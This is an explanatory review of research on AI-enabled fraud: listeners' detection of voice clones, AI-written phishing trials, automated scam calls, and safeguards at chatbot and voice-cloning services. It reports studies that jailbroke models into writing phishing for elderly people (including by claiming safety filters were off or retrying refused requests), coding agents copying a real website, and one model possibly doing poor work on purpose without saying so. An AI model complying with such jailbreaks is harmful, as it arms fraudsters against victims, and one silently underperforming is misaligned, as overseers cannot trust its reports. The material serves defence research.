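This number is very weak evidence. Listeners could answer "uncertain", which counted as wrong, so 50% is not the right benchmark. All 16 clips came from two human speakers and two AI voices, and a different pair of actors might have produced a different result. The AI voices were also generic, not cloned. The d′ of about zero shows only that these listeners could not tell these two human voices from these two AI voices.

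### Training listeners

Early evidence on training showed a small effect. In *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 people listened to English or Mandarin speech, some of it from a synthesiser that was already dated. Those who judged one clip at a time caught 73% of the fakes and recognised 68% of the real clips. Half of the participants had first heard five labelled fakes, which raised their confidence-weighted scores by about 3.8 points.

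Replaying the clips did not help people, but they did better when they could compare a real and a fake version of the same sentence, picking out the fake 86% of the time. The target of a fraudulent call, however, does not have a recording of the real director saying the same words.

In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 30 Mandarin speakers a longer lesson while recording their brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). The participants judged 297 sentences, listened to 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI", and then judged 297 new sentences. An open-source program generated the AI speech by imitating three speakers. The researchers fine-tuned the program on each speaker's voice to make one set of clones, and made a cruder set without this further training.

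For the better clones, d′ was 0.27 before the lesson and 0.34 after it, a difference that could be due to chance. An unbiased listener would go from about 55% to 57% correct. For the cruder clones, d′ rose from 0.51 to 0.76, but this was not statistically significant either after correction for the number of comparisons. The lesson did change how readily people answered "AI". Yang and colleagues suggest that listeners may simply have noticed that two-thirds of the training recordings were synthetic.

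The brain recordings were more encouraging. After the lesson, but not before, the brain's response to the rhythm of the speech differed between human and AI voices, starting about 55 milliseconds after the sound. Yang and colleagues think a better course might teach people to use this difference. That is reasonable, but everyone in the study took the lesson, so the change might have come from hearing hundreds of sentences instead of from the lesson. Two other analyses of the recordings showed little difference between the voices, and a difference in brain response won't keep a person from paying a scammer unless the person notices something.

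People may need to know what to listen for. *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features* (Bhalli, Naqvi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on undergraduates. Two linguists chose five features that often sounded wrong in fake speech: pitch, pauses, breathing, overall sound quality, and the small burst of air in consonants such as "p" and "t". Some classes took a 15-to-20-minute lesson on these features, while others read an article about audio deepfakes. Of the 264 students enrolled, 129 finished the study.

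Students who took the lesson improved by one percentage point, which was not statistically significant, while those who read the article improved by a statistically significant four points. This result doesn't support teaching the features. It also doesn't justify recommending the article, because the researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual students, only about 30 students were in the reading group, and only four of the 20 test clips were real.

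The lesson may have made students more suspicious rather than better at telling real voices from fake ones. When trained students returned to clips they had marked "unsure", they correctly identified 85% of the fakes but only about 20% of the real ones. If they called all the other real clips fake, their d′ on these clips was only about 0.2, where guessing would give 0.

Practice with immediate feedback has done slightly better. In Müller and Choong's game, which showed players the right answer after every clip, accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15 rounds. It levelled off after about 20. Most people stopped early, and part of the rise may be due to better players staying.

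### Lessons from AI-generated faces

Training can work much better for faces. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, trained 45 people and then tested them on new faces. Every participant improved, and average accuracy nearly doubled. A control study ruled out practice at the test as the explanation. A Canadian team repeated the result online, and MacLaurin, in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, reports that its participants improved by nearly 30 per cent (presumably percentage points) in under an hour.

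According to the Australian National University's statement *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), the researchers drew attention to six overall qualities rather than to flaws: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones. Scientific American explains that image generators build a face from patterns shared across millions of pictures, so the result tends towards the average.

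By contrast, the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* describes a short course on visible mistakes, such as misaligned teeth and mismatched earrings. After the course, ordinary participants scored 51%, and "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional memory for faces, scored 64%.

Before training, viewers often took symmetry and good proportions as signs of a real person, when these qualities in fact suggest an AI-generated face. Their average nearly doubled with training, so it must have started at about 50% or below. The training could therefore improve results greatly by correcting a mistaken belief about something viewers could already see. No comparable cue is known for cloned voices. A clone also copies one particular person, so it has less room to drift towards an average.

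Two studies found differences that people might be able to use as cues. Lavan and colleagues' listeners rated clones as slightly more dominant than real voices, at 49 against 44 on a 100-point scale, and Yang and colleagues measured a difference in how the loudness of human and synthetic speech rises and falls. A voice course modelled on the face training would be worth testing, but these differences are small.

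Any cue may also disappear when the generator changes. Dawel's team trained and tested people only on faces from StyleGAN, one family of generators. ANU says the researchers still need to find out whether the skill carries over to other AI faces and whether it lasts. In ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), James Dunn, who also worked on the face training, says faces from the most advanced systems "aren't so easily detectable anymore".

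Skill at detecting one kind of fake voice may not carry over well to others. Müller and Choong's players caught about 75% of fakes from one older type of synthesiser but only 61% of those from commercial services. An employer who trained staff on old examples could easily overestimate what they had learned. Updating the examples would help only if the newest clones still had faults that people could hear.

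### What the laboratory leaves out

None of these experiments put a listener in the position of Ruth, the invoice clerk in the earlier example.

**Sound quality** on a phone call helps the criminal. The participants listened to clean digital recordings, often through headphones. An ordinary phone line removes much of the high-frequency detail in speech and adds distortion, which can hide traces of synthesis and make a real voice sound strange. Barrington and colleagues similarly advise against using background noise as a clue. Their listeners mentioned it 79 times, but it did not help them tell clones from real voices.

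**Familiarity** could help Ruth, since she knows how Martin, the director, talks. Lavan and colleagues point out that people recognise the voices of partners and friends very reliably, and that a clone good enough to fool strangers may not fool people who know the speaker. But *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Barnekow and colleagues in which knowing the speaker did not make a clone obvious. The listeners knew the professor whose voice was cloned, but they recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time. They could also answer "no idea", so this is not necessarily worse than guessing, and a lecturer's voice is less familiar than a spouse's.

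The effect of **fear and hurry** on people's ability to detect cloned voices is almost untested. Gohsen and colleagues asked 30 people to judge real and cloned newsreaders while doing a simple memory exercise. The exercise did not generally make their judgments less accurate, and they did better when related news footage played alongside the voice. But a light mental task is a poor substitute for the fear of hearing a daughter scream or the pressure of a boss insisting on a deadline.

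Expectation probably matters most. Nearly everyone in these studies knew that some voices were fake, and often about half the voices were. Lavan and colleagues found that the setting can change judgements. Their listeners called the same human recordings human 81% of the time when the other clips were generic AI voices, but only 62% when the others were clones. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) also cites an experiment in which prior information about possible fakes affected recognition.

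A warning may add little once people are already looking for fakes. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of a recording that sounded artificial. They told some that a malicious actor was targeting a social media platform and others that they were evaluating a promising technology. The framing had no overall effect on accuracy. But all participants were searching for synthetic speech, so the experiment does not show how a warning affects someone who would not otherwise have considered that a voice might be fake. Barrington and colleagues' identity task comes closest to testing unsuspecting listeners, and its participants usually accepted the clone as the same person.

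### Listening for flaws or checking the caller

A strange-sounding voice is still a reason to be suspicious, but a natural-sounding one is not a reason to trust the caller. Suppose Ruth expects 10% of urgent requests to pay a new account to be fraudulent, and every fraudster uses a clone. If she could judge voices as well as Barrington and colleagues' listeners, the chance of fraud would fall to about 6% when she thought the voice was real and rise to about 17% when she thought it was fake. With the clones in Lavan and colleagues' first test, the chances would be about 9% and 11%. None of these probabilities is low enough to justify sending $50,000 or high enough to justify the risk of refusing a genuine director.

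The flaws people listen for are also unreliable. Mai and colleagues' participants gave the same reasons, such as pauses, tone and intonation, whether their answers were right or wrong. Bhatti and colleagues wrote "um" and "uh" into the scripts for their AI voices, and listeners cited such hesitations as proof that a human was speaking. Many listeners were confident in their wrong answers. Teaching people a list of old flaws could therefore do harm if they feel reassured when they don't hear them, much as some employees in the phishing trials felt protected by a training page.

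People can no longer treat the absence of audible flaws in a voice as proof that a caller is genuine. It is better to teach them that a cloned voice can sound exactly right, and that a request for money, a password or secrecy should itself prompt a check. A call-back check does not depend on the quality of the clone, and it also exposes a human mimic. If the suspicion is mistaken, the check only briefly delays a genuine caller.

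## Experiments that try AI-made scams on people

AI-written phishing emails fool people about as often as those by professional writers, and they cost far less to produce. AI systems can also be more persuasive than skilled humans in text conversations, although the experiments that show this did not involve fraud.

In the chain model, a more persuasive message raises the share of targets who comply, while a message that is cheaper to produce lets criminals make more attempts or send personal messages to people who used to get only mass emails. Training that worked on old scams should still work on a larger number of similar ones, but it may fail on scams that lack the warning signs it taught people to look for.

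### AI-written and professionally written emails

The largest direct comparison is *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same three briefs, and the security team of a large American university sent one of the six to each of 9,129 employees. All six bypassed the spam filters and seemed to come from inside the university, as they would if a criminal had taken over a colleague's account.

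| Subject of the email | Clicked: human-written | Clicked: AI-written | Entered data: human-written | Entered data: AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor asks about professional development | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Remote job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

Overall, GPT-4's emails drew 1.2 percentage points more clicks, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 clearly did better only with the eclipse email. Each author wrote one email per subject, so this result may reflect those two emails more than their authors' general skill. The subject mattered much more than the author, since the supervisor emails drew over four times as many clicks as the job offers.

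Bethany and colleagues also edited the professional's drafts to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personal detail and urgency. This made the comparison of wording fair, but a professional free to choose the whole approach might have done better.

A smaller experiment used an AI system that also researched its targets. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who expected to receive marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of phishing and recorded clicks. The click rate was 12% for ordinary spam, 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct before sending.

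Each group had only about 25 people, so the margin of error on the difference between the experts and the automated AI is about 28 percentage points in either direction. The experiment shows that both did better than ordinary spam, but not that they were equally good. The two methods also differed in how much they personalized the emails. The AI system looked up each target online and wrote each one a separate email, while the experts wrote a single invitation to join a research project and sent it to their whole group.

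AI had improved quickly to reach this level. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) used a similar four-group design with GPT-4. According to Heiding and colleagues, several studies from that period found that AI needed human help to match experts.

### Older volunteers

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) got well-known AI models to write phishing emails despite the models' safeguards, then sent the emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Each person received one to three emails, 268 in total, and 12 people clicked on a link, which is 11% of the people and 4.5% of the emails. In a sample this small, the result is consistent with a true share of about 6% to 18% of people.

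The experiment shows that AI-written phishing can fool older people. It doesn't show that AI-written phishing fools them more often than human-written phishing, because no participant received a message written by a human.

The 11% could be too low. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more wary. Some belonged to a seniors' computer club and were probably more comfortable online than most people their age.

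It could also be too high, because Heiding and Lermen count every click as a compromise. Their links led only to a page explaining the study, and some of the 12 people who clicked would presumably have stopped when a real scam site asked for a password or card number. At Bethany and colleagues' university, 44% of the people who clicked went on to enter data. At that rate, about five of the older volunteers, or 5% of the group, would have entered data. The volunteers' rate might well be lower, since the university's emails seemed to come from colleagues.

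Eight of the 12 successful emails came from Meta's model, three from Grok and one from Claude, while more than 70 emails from GPT and DeepSeek got no clicks. These numbers are too small to rank the models by persuasiveness, and the emails used different templates. One person who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

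Trials with employees can include the comparison missing here. Heiding and Lermen describe one by Weinz and colleagues (2025), who ran simulated phishing at three organisations using conventional emails, emails with QR codes and AI-written emails. The conventional emails are the comparison group, and this kind of simulation records what employees do, not their opinions.

### Personal details

Criminals used to choose between cheap mass emails and expensive personal ones. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) tested how far AI removes the need to choose by having five models write emails based on people's public Instagram posts. About ten posts per person were enough, and each email cost less than one cent.

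For ethical reasons, the researchers did not send the emails to the Instagram users. They asked 70 paid online volunteers to rate emails for suspiciousness on a five-point scale. Half the volunteers saw AI-written emails, and the other half saw real phishing emails from an industry database. The AI-written emails scored 2.75 on average, and the real phishing emails scored 4.44. Volunteers found the AI-written emails slightly less suspicious than genuine office emails, which scored 3.11 in the same group.

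That gap probably overstates the advantage of AI. The database contains phishing that somebody recognised and reported, so the most convincing human-written scams may be missing from it. The volunteers were also not the targets, so they could not notice when an email got a detail of the target's life wrong. Finally, their opinions about screenshots may not predict whether people would click.

For *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues asked 180 American workers about their jobs and had GPT-4o use the answers to write phishing emails at four levels of detail. The workers then judged emails written about themselves. The simplest emails mentioned only the person's workplace, while the most detailed added the person's name, job title, duties, a colleague and a shared project. The study compared only these levels of detail and included no human-written or genuine emails.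 All the participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing.

When the emails included more detail, their average convincingness rating rose from 57 to 64 out of 100, and the share of responses in which people said they would open the link rose from 32% to 43%. People might behave differently with a real inbox. Wrong details had the opposite effect. One participant distrusted an email that mentioned lesson plans because their job did not involve any.

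Personal detail also made people less likely to say they would report the email. That answer fell from about 25% of all responses at the lowest level of detail to about 16% at the highest. If employees react the same way at work, personalised phishing would reduce the reporting that seemed valuable in the workplace trials.

Francia and colleagues also describe a field experiment by Czybik and colleagues, who sent AI-written emails based on web searches to about 7,700 people and counted clicks. That experiment comes much closer to showing what a criminal could achieve with personal details.

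### The cost of each attempt

Heiding and colleagues estimated what a phisher would earn with and without AI. In simplified notation, their model is:

profit per email = *c* × *q* × *m* − *w* × *t* − *f*

Here *c* is the chance of a click, *q* is the chance that a click leads to a payment, and *m* is the payment. The phisher works *t* hours at a cost of *w* per hour, and *f* covers small expenses such as computing and web addresses.

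The click rate is about 54% with or without AI. Heiding and colleagues set the payment at $136 and took a middle value for *q*, 2.35%, from ordinary online marketing. An email then brings in about $1.70 either way. An expert needs half an hour per email, which costs about $17 at an average American wage, so the email loses about $15.50. The AI system needs about one minute of human time, so in this model its email makes a profit of about $1.10, even though it fools no more people than the expert's.

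However, the comparison overstates the cost of using human experts. It includes half an hour of their work for every recipient, although in the experiment one email went to a group of about 25. Dividing the half hour among those recipients lowers the cost to about 70 cents each, which makes the two methods almost equally profitable. AI saves the most money when every target needs a different message.

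The value of *q* is also a guess, since nobody knows how often a click on a phishing link leads to a payment. The criminal must first build the system, which Heiding and colleagues estimate costs about $16,000. At Russian wages and the middle value of *q*, the criminal would need about 10,000 targets to earn that back.

### Automated phone calls

AI can also hold a scam conversation by phone. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested a system called ViKing on 240 people, who played a secretary at an invented company. Each person received three calls and did not know that AI was making them. Two calls were harmless. In the third, the caller tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or her social security number, all made up for the experiment. The system used stock voices, not clones of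 anyone the participants knew.

In total, 124 of the 240 participants (52%) gave away the information. The rate depended heavily on what the researchers had told them beforehand. There were 60 people in each of four groups:

| Instructions before the calls | Gave away the information |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 77% |
| Also, do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 58% |
| Also, examples of sensitive information | 38% |
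| Also, the company has suffered telephone scams before | 33% |

The strongest warnings cut disclosure by more than half, a far larger effect than phishing training had at UC San Diego Health. But the researchers recruited the four groups one after another instead of assigning people at random. People also heard the warnings minutes before the calls, and the warnings named the kinds of information the caller would try to get. A course that employees took months ago would probably have a much smaller effect.

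These warnings told people what not to give away, whoever was asking, rather than how to recognise an artificial voice. Of the 116 people who withheld the information, 48 put the caller off, for example by suggesting an email to the company's general address. In a real office, that would give someone else a chance to check the request.

The ViKing experiment had no human callers for comparison, so it can't show whether AI callers do better than human scammers. The 52% is also a poor guide to how often such calls would work in practice, because the participants were acting, had nothing to lose and knew that answering callers was their task. The cost per successful call is more informative. It ranged from $0.50 to $1.16, depending on how strongly the researchers had warned the participants.

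### Persuasion in open conversation

Many frauds involve days or weeks of conversation, which a test with one email or a short call does not capture. The best evidence on what current models can do in conversation comes from research on honest persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems ranged from GPT-4o to newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

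In one experiment, AI shifted people's views on British policy by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than competitive debaters did. The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they had cash incentives and paid time to prepare. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

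Giving away real money is closer to what a fraud victim does than changing an opinion is. But the charity was genuine, and the experiment did not test whether AI can overcome the suspicion that a stranger's request for money normally raises. The result therefore does not show that AI is three times as good at fraud.

AI's advantage also depended on the speed and length of its replies. AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write at a human pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

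An AI caller would need about two minutes to say 294 words, so much of this advantage would probably disappear on the phone. AI may therefore improve on human scammers more in text chats, where many romance and investment frauds develop, than in calls like the one to Ruth, the invoice clerk. But few criminals are as persuasive as a champion debater, so an AI that only matched one would still make the average scam call more persuasive.

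### Which lessons still work

In Bethany and colleagues' experiment, the university trained its staff every year, tested them every month and sent them a weekly warning about current scams. The warnings listed suspicious grammar among the signs to look for. Of the 463 people who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire afterwards, and all but one of these said they had checked something about the email first. Some had looked for typing errors, which are no longer a reliable sign of phishing.

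Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues show how much this cue has weakened. They used AI models to grade thousands of emails and checked a sample of the grades against human judgement. About 51% of the real phishing emails read like natural English and 9% were personalised, compared with practically all and between 75% and 92% of the AI-written ones, depending on the model. An employee who caught every clumsy email would have stopped about half of the real phishing emails and almost none of the AI-written ones.

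Teaching people to recognise AI's writing style would help only briefly. Some participants in Francia and colleagues' study distrusted stock phrases such as "I hope this finds you well", but a criminal can tell the model to leave them out.

An unusual request is harder to disguise, because the criminal eventually has to ask for the money or the password. In Francia and colleagues' study, 76% of participants' comments about what an email asked them to do gave it as a reason for suspicion. For comments about the channel, such as an email about something that normally comes through Microsoft Teams, the figure was 94%. ViKing's warnings were also about the request.

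This approach is limited because attackers can choose requests that look routine. The most successful emails at the university asked staff to enter some information about professional development for their supervisor. Paying invoices is just as routine for Ruth, so her training needs a more definite trigger than "anything unusual", such as any payment to a new account.

### Testing trained and untrained people

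No experiment appears to have compared how trained and untrained employees respond to AI-made scams during their ordinary work. ViKing's warnings come closest. Bethany and colleagues also describe an early study in which people judged whether emails written by humans and by GPT-3 were genuine. The human-written emails were more deceptive, even after participants had received some training. That result is out of date because GPT-3 is a much older model, and the participants were not dealing with the emails at work.

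A proper test would randomly assign employees to training or no training, wait several weeks, and then send both groups AI-written and human-written scams on the same subjects. It would need several emails of each kind, so that one unusually convincing email could not skew the results. It should also count passwords entered, reports and call-back checks as well as clicks.

Such a test would have to be large. Suppose 12% of untrained employees click on an AI-written email and training reduces this by 12%, to about 10.6%, the same relative reduction as for ordinary phishing at UC San Diego Health. If each person received one email, the test would need about 7,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Showing that training works on human-written emails but not at all on AI-written ones would take about four times as many people in total. A big employer could use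 fewer people by sending each of them several emails.

A telephone test could be much smaller if training had an effect anywhere near that of ViKing's warnings. An employer could clone a consenting manager's voice, use it to phone clerks and request a payment that the finance system would block, and count how many clerks called the manager back. The test would be hard to run without disrupting the business, as the cancelled CEO-fraud email in Lain and colleagues' first trial suggests.

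## Tests of whether AI services turn impersonators away

In a 2025 test, some leading chatbots complied with nearly all scam requests of certain kinds, while others complied far less often. An audit the same year found that four of six voice-cloning services would copy a person's voice once the user ticked a box. Some developers have since added stronger checks, but there is little independent evidence on how well they stop fraud.

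### Three layers of defence

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three layers of protection for one of the company's main models: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and a search for abuse afterwards.

To train refusals, a developer collects harmful requests, such as one for a phishing email, and decides how the model should respond to each. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make such responses more likely. The developer also has to include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as a question about how phishing works, or the model may learn to refuse anything that mentions the subject. Training makes refusal more likely but not certain, so rewording a request can change the response.

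A classifier is a separate program that scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. An input filter checks the user's request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's draft before it reaches the user. If the score is above a threshold, the service can withhold the answer or pass the conversation to a less capable model. A lower threshold stops more scams but also blocks more honest users. OpenAI has also added classifiers that examine a model's internal activity, but it built these to detect hacking.

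Developers can monitor an account for patterns across conversations over days or weeks, then restrict or ban it. OpenAI says its safeguards have become better at using context from several conversations, and that it handles accounts it considers risky more cautiously.

Safeguards help most when they fail on different requests. Suppose training a model to refuse stops 80% of scam requests and a filter also stops 80%. If their failures are unrelated, only 4% of requests get past both, but if both miss the same innocent-looking requests, 20% get through, as many as without the filter.

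### Why one message is hard to judge

A thief, a novelist and a bank might all ask an AI model, in the same words, for a short message in which a grandchild in trouble begs a grandparent for money. The thief could send it to a victim, the novelist could put it in a chapter, and the bank could print it in a leaflet about fraud. Heiding and Lermen point out that a malicious message and a legitimate one can be identical. They were discussing software that detects scams, but the same problem arises when a model has to accept or refuse a request to write a message.

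A standard rule of probability shows what a service can learn from a request:

odds of a scammer after the evidence = odds before × (how often scammers produce this evidence ÷ how often honest users do)

Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask for the grandchild's message is a scammer. If scammers and honest users word the request alike, the ratio in brackets is 1, and the wording does not change the odds that a user is a scammer. A service that refused every such request would turn away 999 honest people for each scammer.

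The account's history can be much more informative. Suppose the user then requests 40 versions with different names, and scammers do this 200 times as often as honest users. The chance that the user is a scammer rises from 0.1% to about 17%. If the user also asks for a copy of a bank's login page, and scammers do that 50 times as often, the chance reaches about 91%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the two signs as independent, but it shows why monitoring an account can catch people whom the service couldn't fairly refuse on the basis of any single request. Scammers can make monitoring less effective by spreading their requests over several accounts.

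### A refusal test of 2025 models

Before emailing their older volunteers, Heiding and Lermen tested how readily six models would write scam messages aimed at older people. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek's v3.1 chat model and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. All six date from 2025, and the results don't cover the newer models their developers have since released.

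The researchers made four kinds of request. In some they openly asked for a phishing message, in some they gave a respectable-sounding reason, in some they gave no reason, and in some they claimed that the safety filters were off. Each model received ten requests of each kind, for a total of 240 trials. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the responses. It counted any scam message as a failure, even one with an educational disclaimer, and counted a response that changed the subject to fraud prevention as a refusal.

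Claude and GPT-5 complied least often. Each of the other four models complied with at least 70% of requests in one or more categories, and some almost never refused requests in certain categories. Meta's model wrote one of the emails that the volunteers received even though the request openly stated that the aim was to scam people for money.

The exact rates are uncertain, because seven failures in ten trials are consistent with a true failure rate from about 40% to 89%. The researchers also used a model to generate variations on a few human-written requests, and ten similar requests may provide less information than ten unrelated ones. The differences between developers are more useful. All six companies had capable models in the same year, yet some models refused far more often than others, which suggests that refusal rates depend heavily on how much effort a developer puts into them.

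The test may exaggerate the failures. A model failed if it wrote the grandchild's plea without asking why, but many people who make that request may be honest. Requests that cite research are also ambiguous. Heiding and Lermen, for example, were researchers who needed scam emails for a legitimate study.

They also sent their requests through the interfaces that programmers use, which may lack the safety instructions in an AI company's own chat app. Anthropic reports that such instructions improved how Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, handled harmful requests. However, criminals can use the programmers' interfaces too.

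In another way, the test understates the problem, since Heiding and Lermen note that users can easily repeat or slightly change a request. If a model refuses 80% of the time and each try is independent, a user has a 67% chance of getting at least one scam message in five tries and 89% in ten. Real tries are not fully independent, because a model that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse it again. Repeated tries also leave a record, so a user who keeps trying until the model complies may be easier for the developer to spot.

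### Fake websites

A phishing email often leads to a fake login page, and AI can build that too. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026) tested 40 coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little human help. They asked the agents to copy a real website and presented the task as part of a university course. No agent refused outright.

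Agents that were willing to help did not always produce a usable page. Of the 37 agents with individual results, 16 never produced a page that would load. Malloy and Tegawende also scored how closely the working pages resembled the original, with the best copy set at 100% and the worst at 0%. Three of OpenAI's models scored above 90%, while no other developer's model scored above 31%. Criminals can choose the best agent, so the failures of the others offer little protection.

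The lack of refusals is less alarming than it appears, because copying a page's design is ordinary work for a web developer and every agent received the same harmless explanation. The study had no comparison group of openly criminal requests, so it cannot show whether the agents would have refused those.

Malloy and Tegawende raise the possibility that some advanced models recognised the risk and deliberately did poor work without saying so. Claude Opus 4.5 produced no working page and used only about 500 tokens (words or parts of words), while the other Claude models used hundreds of thousands or more. This could have been a refusal that the researchers did not count, or a technical fault.

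### What developers report about 2026 models

Developers publish their own safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These tests usually cover many kinds of harm together, so they give only a rough idea of how well models refuse to help with fraud.

OpenAI gives the most specific account. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model acts more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when users ask it to carry out tasks that would help them commit fraud. The overview also reports an improvement when the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request, as with the grandchild's plea.

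OpenAI gives clearer numbers for hacking. In its tests of hacking requests meant to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This suggests that better training can make refusals much harder to evade. The same gain may not be possible for fraud, because a request for a persuasive message about money is more like an everyday writing request than a request for a computer attack is.

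Newer models are not always better at refusing harmful requests. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, tends to raise concerns about a user's end goal earlier in a conversation. That could help when a scammer asks for the script, the victim's details and the fake website one at a time.

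There is little independent evidence on the newest models, although repeating Heiding and Lermen's test on them would take only a few hundred requests. Adding an equal number of honest requests would improve the test, because a model could then not get a perfect score by refusing everything.

### Whose voice is it?

Unlike a text service, a voice-cloning service can check whether the owner of a voice has agreed to have it cloned. This check does not depend on what the voice will say, and an honest user can often prove consent.

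In 2025, most leading services did not ask for proof. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, audited six of them in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* The testers tried to clone the voice of a Consumer Reports employee from existing audio, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). A fraudster would do the same with a recorded talk or video found online. The table draws on NBC Miami's report on the audit.

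| Service | Check before cloning, early 2025 | Price of a custom clone |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box | $5 |
| Speechify | Ticked box | Free |
| PlayHT | Ticked box | Free |
| Lovo | Ticked box | Free |
| Resemble AI | Live recording, but the testers got past it with existing audio | $1 |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement, hard to fake without another cloning service | Free |

A ticked box does not stop a user who is willing to lie, though it may help a company show that the user broke its rules. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that most of the companies also asked for only a name and an email address. A fraudster could therefore stay anonymous. Consumer Reports recommended that services require a unique recorded statement of consent, collect payment details and verify customers' identities.

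The audit tested whether a service would make the clone, not whether the company would later notice a fraud and ban the account. The check before cloning matters most, though, because the victim may already have paid by the time a company bans someone. The audit also cannot show how often criminals used these services.

### How a stronger consent check works

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describes a three-part consent check in *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025). A language model writes a new sentence in which the speaker agrees to the cloning and names the system that will do it. The speaker reads the sentence into a microphone, and speech-recognition software checks that the words match. The cloning system then copies the voice from that recording.

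Suppose the attackers from the earlier example want to clone the voice of Martin, the finance director, and have only his recorded conference talk. They could easily tick a box, but the new sentence stops them because Martin never said it in his talk. If one of the attackers reads it aloud, the system copies that attacker's voice.

Many services let users upload other recordings to improve the clone, so an attacker could read the sentence himself and then upload Martin's talk. To prevent this, the service also has to check that the live reading and the uploaded recordings come from the same person. Software does this by converting each recording into a list of numbers that describe the voice and measuring how similar the lists are.

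*Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish service that works this way for its higher-quality clones. The speaker has 15 minutes to read a sentence that the service picks at random from about three million. The researchers tested the voice match on recordings from 13 people. They report that, at their chosen similarity threshold of 0.45, it would reject 0.5% of genuine readings and accept 0.45% of pairs of recordings from two different people.

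These rates are promising but uncertain. The test included only 84 pairs of recordings from the same speaker. A single wrong rejection would have made the rate 1.2%, so the 0.5% must be an estimate rather than a count. The impostors were other people in the sample, and a criminal might find someone who sounds more like the target.

A bigger weakness is that an attacker could generate the required sentence with a clone from another service. Alania-2 refuses to generate any sentence that it is currently using as a test, but it cannot stop other services from doing so. When Saygili and colleagues compared their quick clones with real recordings of the same speakers, the average similarity was about 0.65. If the consent check measures similarity in the same way, a good clone from elsewhere would probably pass. One service's consent checks therefore depend partly on the checks at others, and criminals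 can also run open-weight cloning models that have none. Checking the live reading for synthetic speech would help if the detector were reliable.

Some services also block the voices of well-known people by comparing each uploaded voice with a list of celebrities, politicians and others at high risk. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* found in an early test that this can be unreliable. Even a perfect list would do little to protect Martin or most families, because no company has their voices on file.

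### What the services have changed

ElevenLabs appears to have made the most important change. In 2025, it described a voice check that applied to its high-fidelity cloning tool. According to its more recent documentation, *Voice cloning*, the check now also covers its instant tool. This matters because a fraudster with one short recording would choose the instant tool, which works with less than two minutes of audio. The company recommends about 30 minutes for the professional version.

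It is unclear whether the instant tool now has this protection. Another current ElevenLabs page, *Safety*, mentions technological verification only for the professional tool. Someone outside the company could settle this by repeating the Consumer Reports audit. ElevenLabs also acknowledges that its check can confirm that the requester was present and taking part, but cannot guarantee that the recording is of the requester's own voice.

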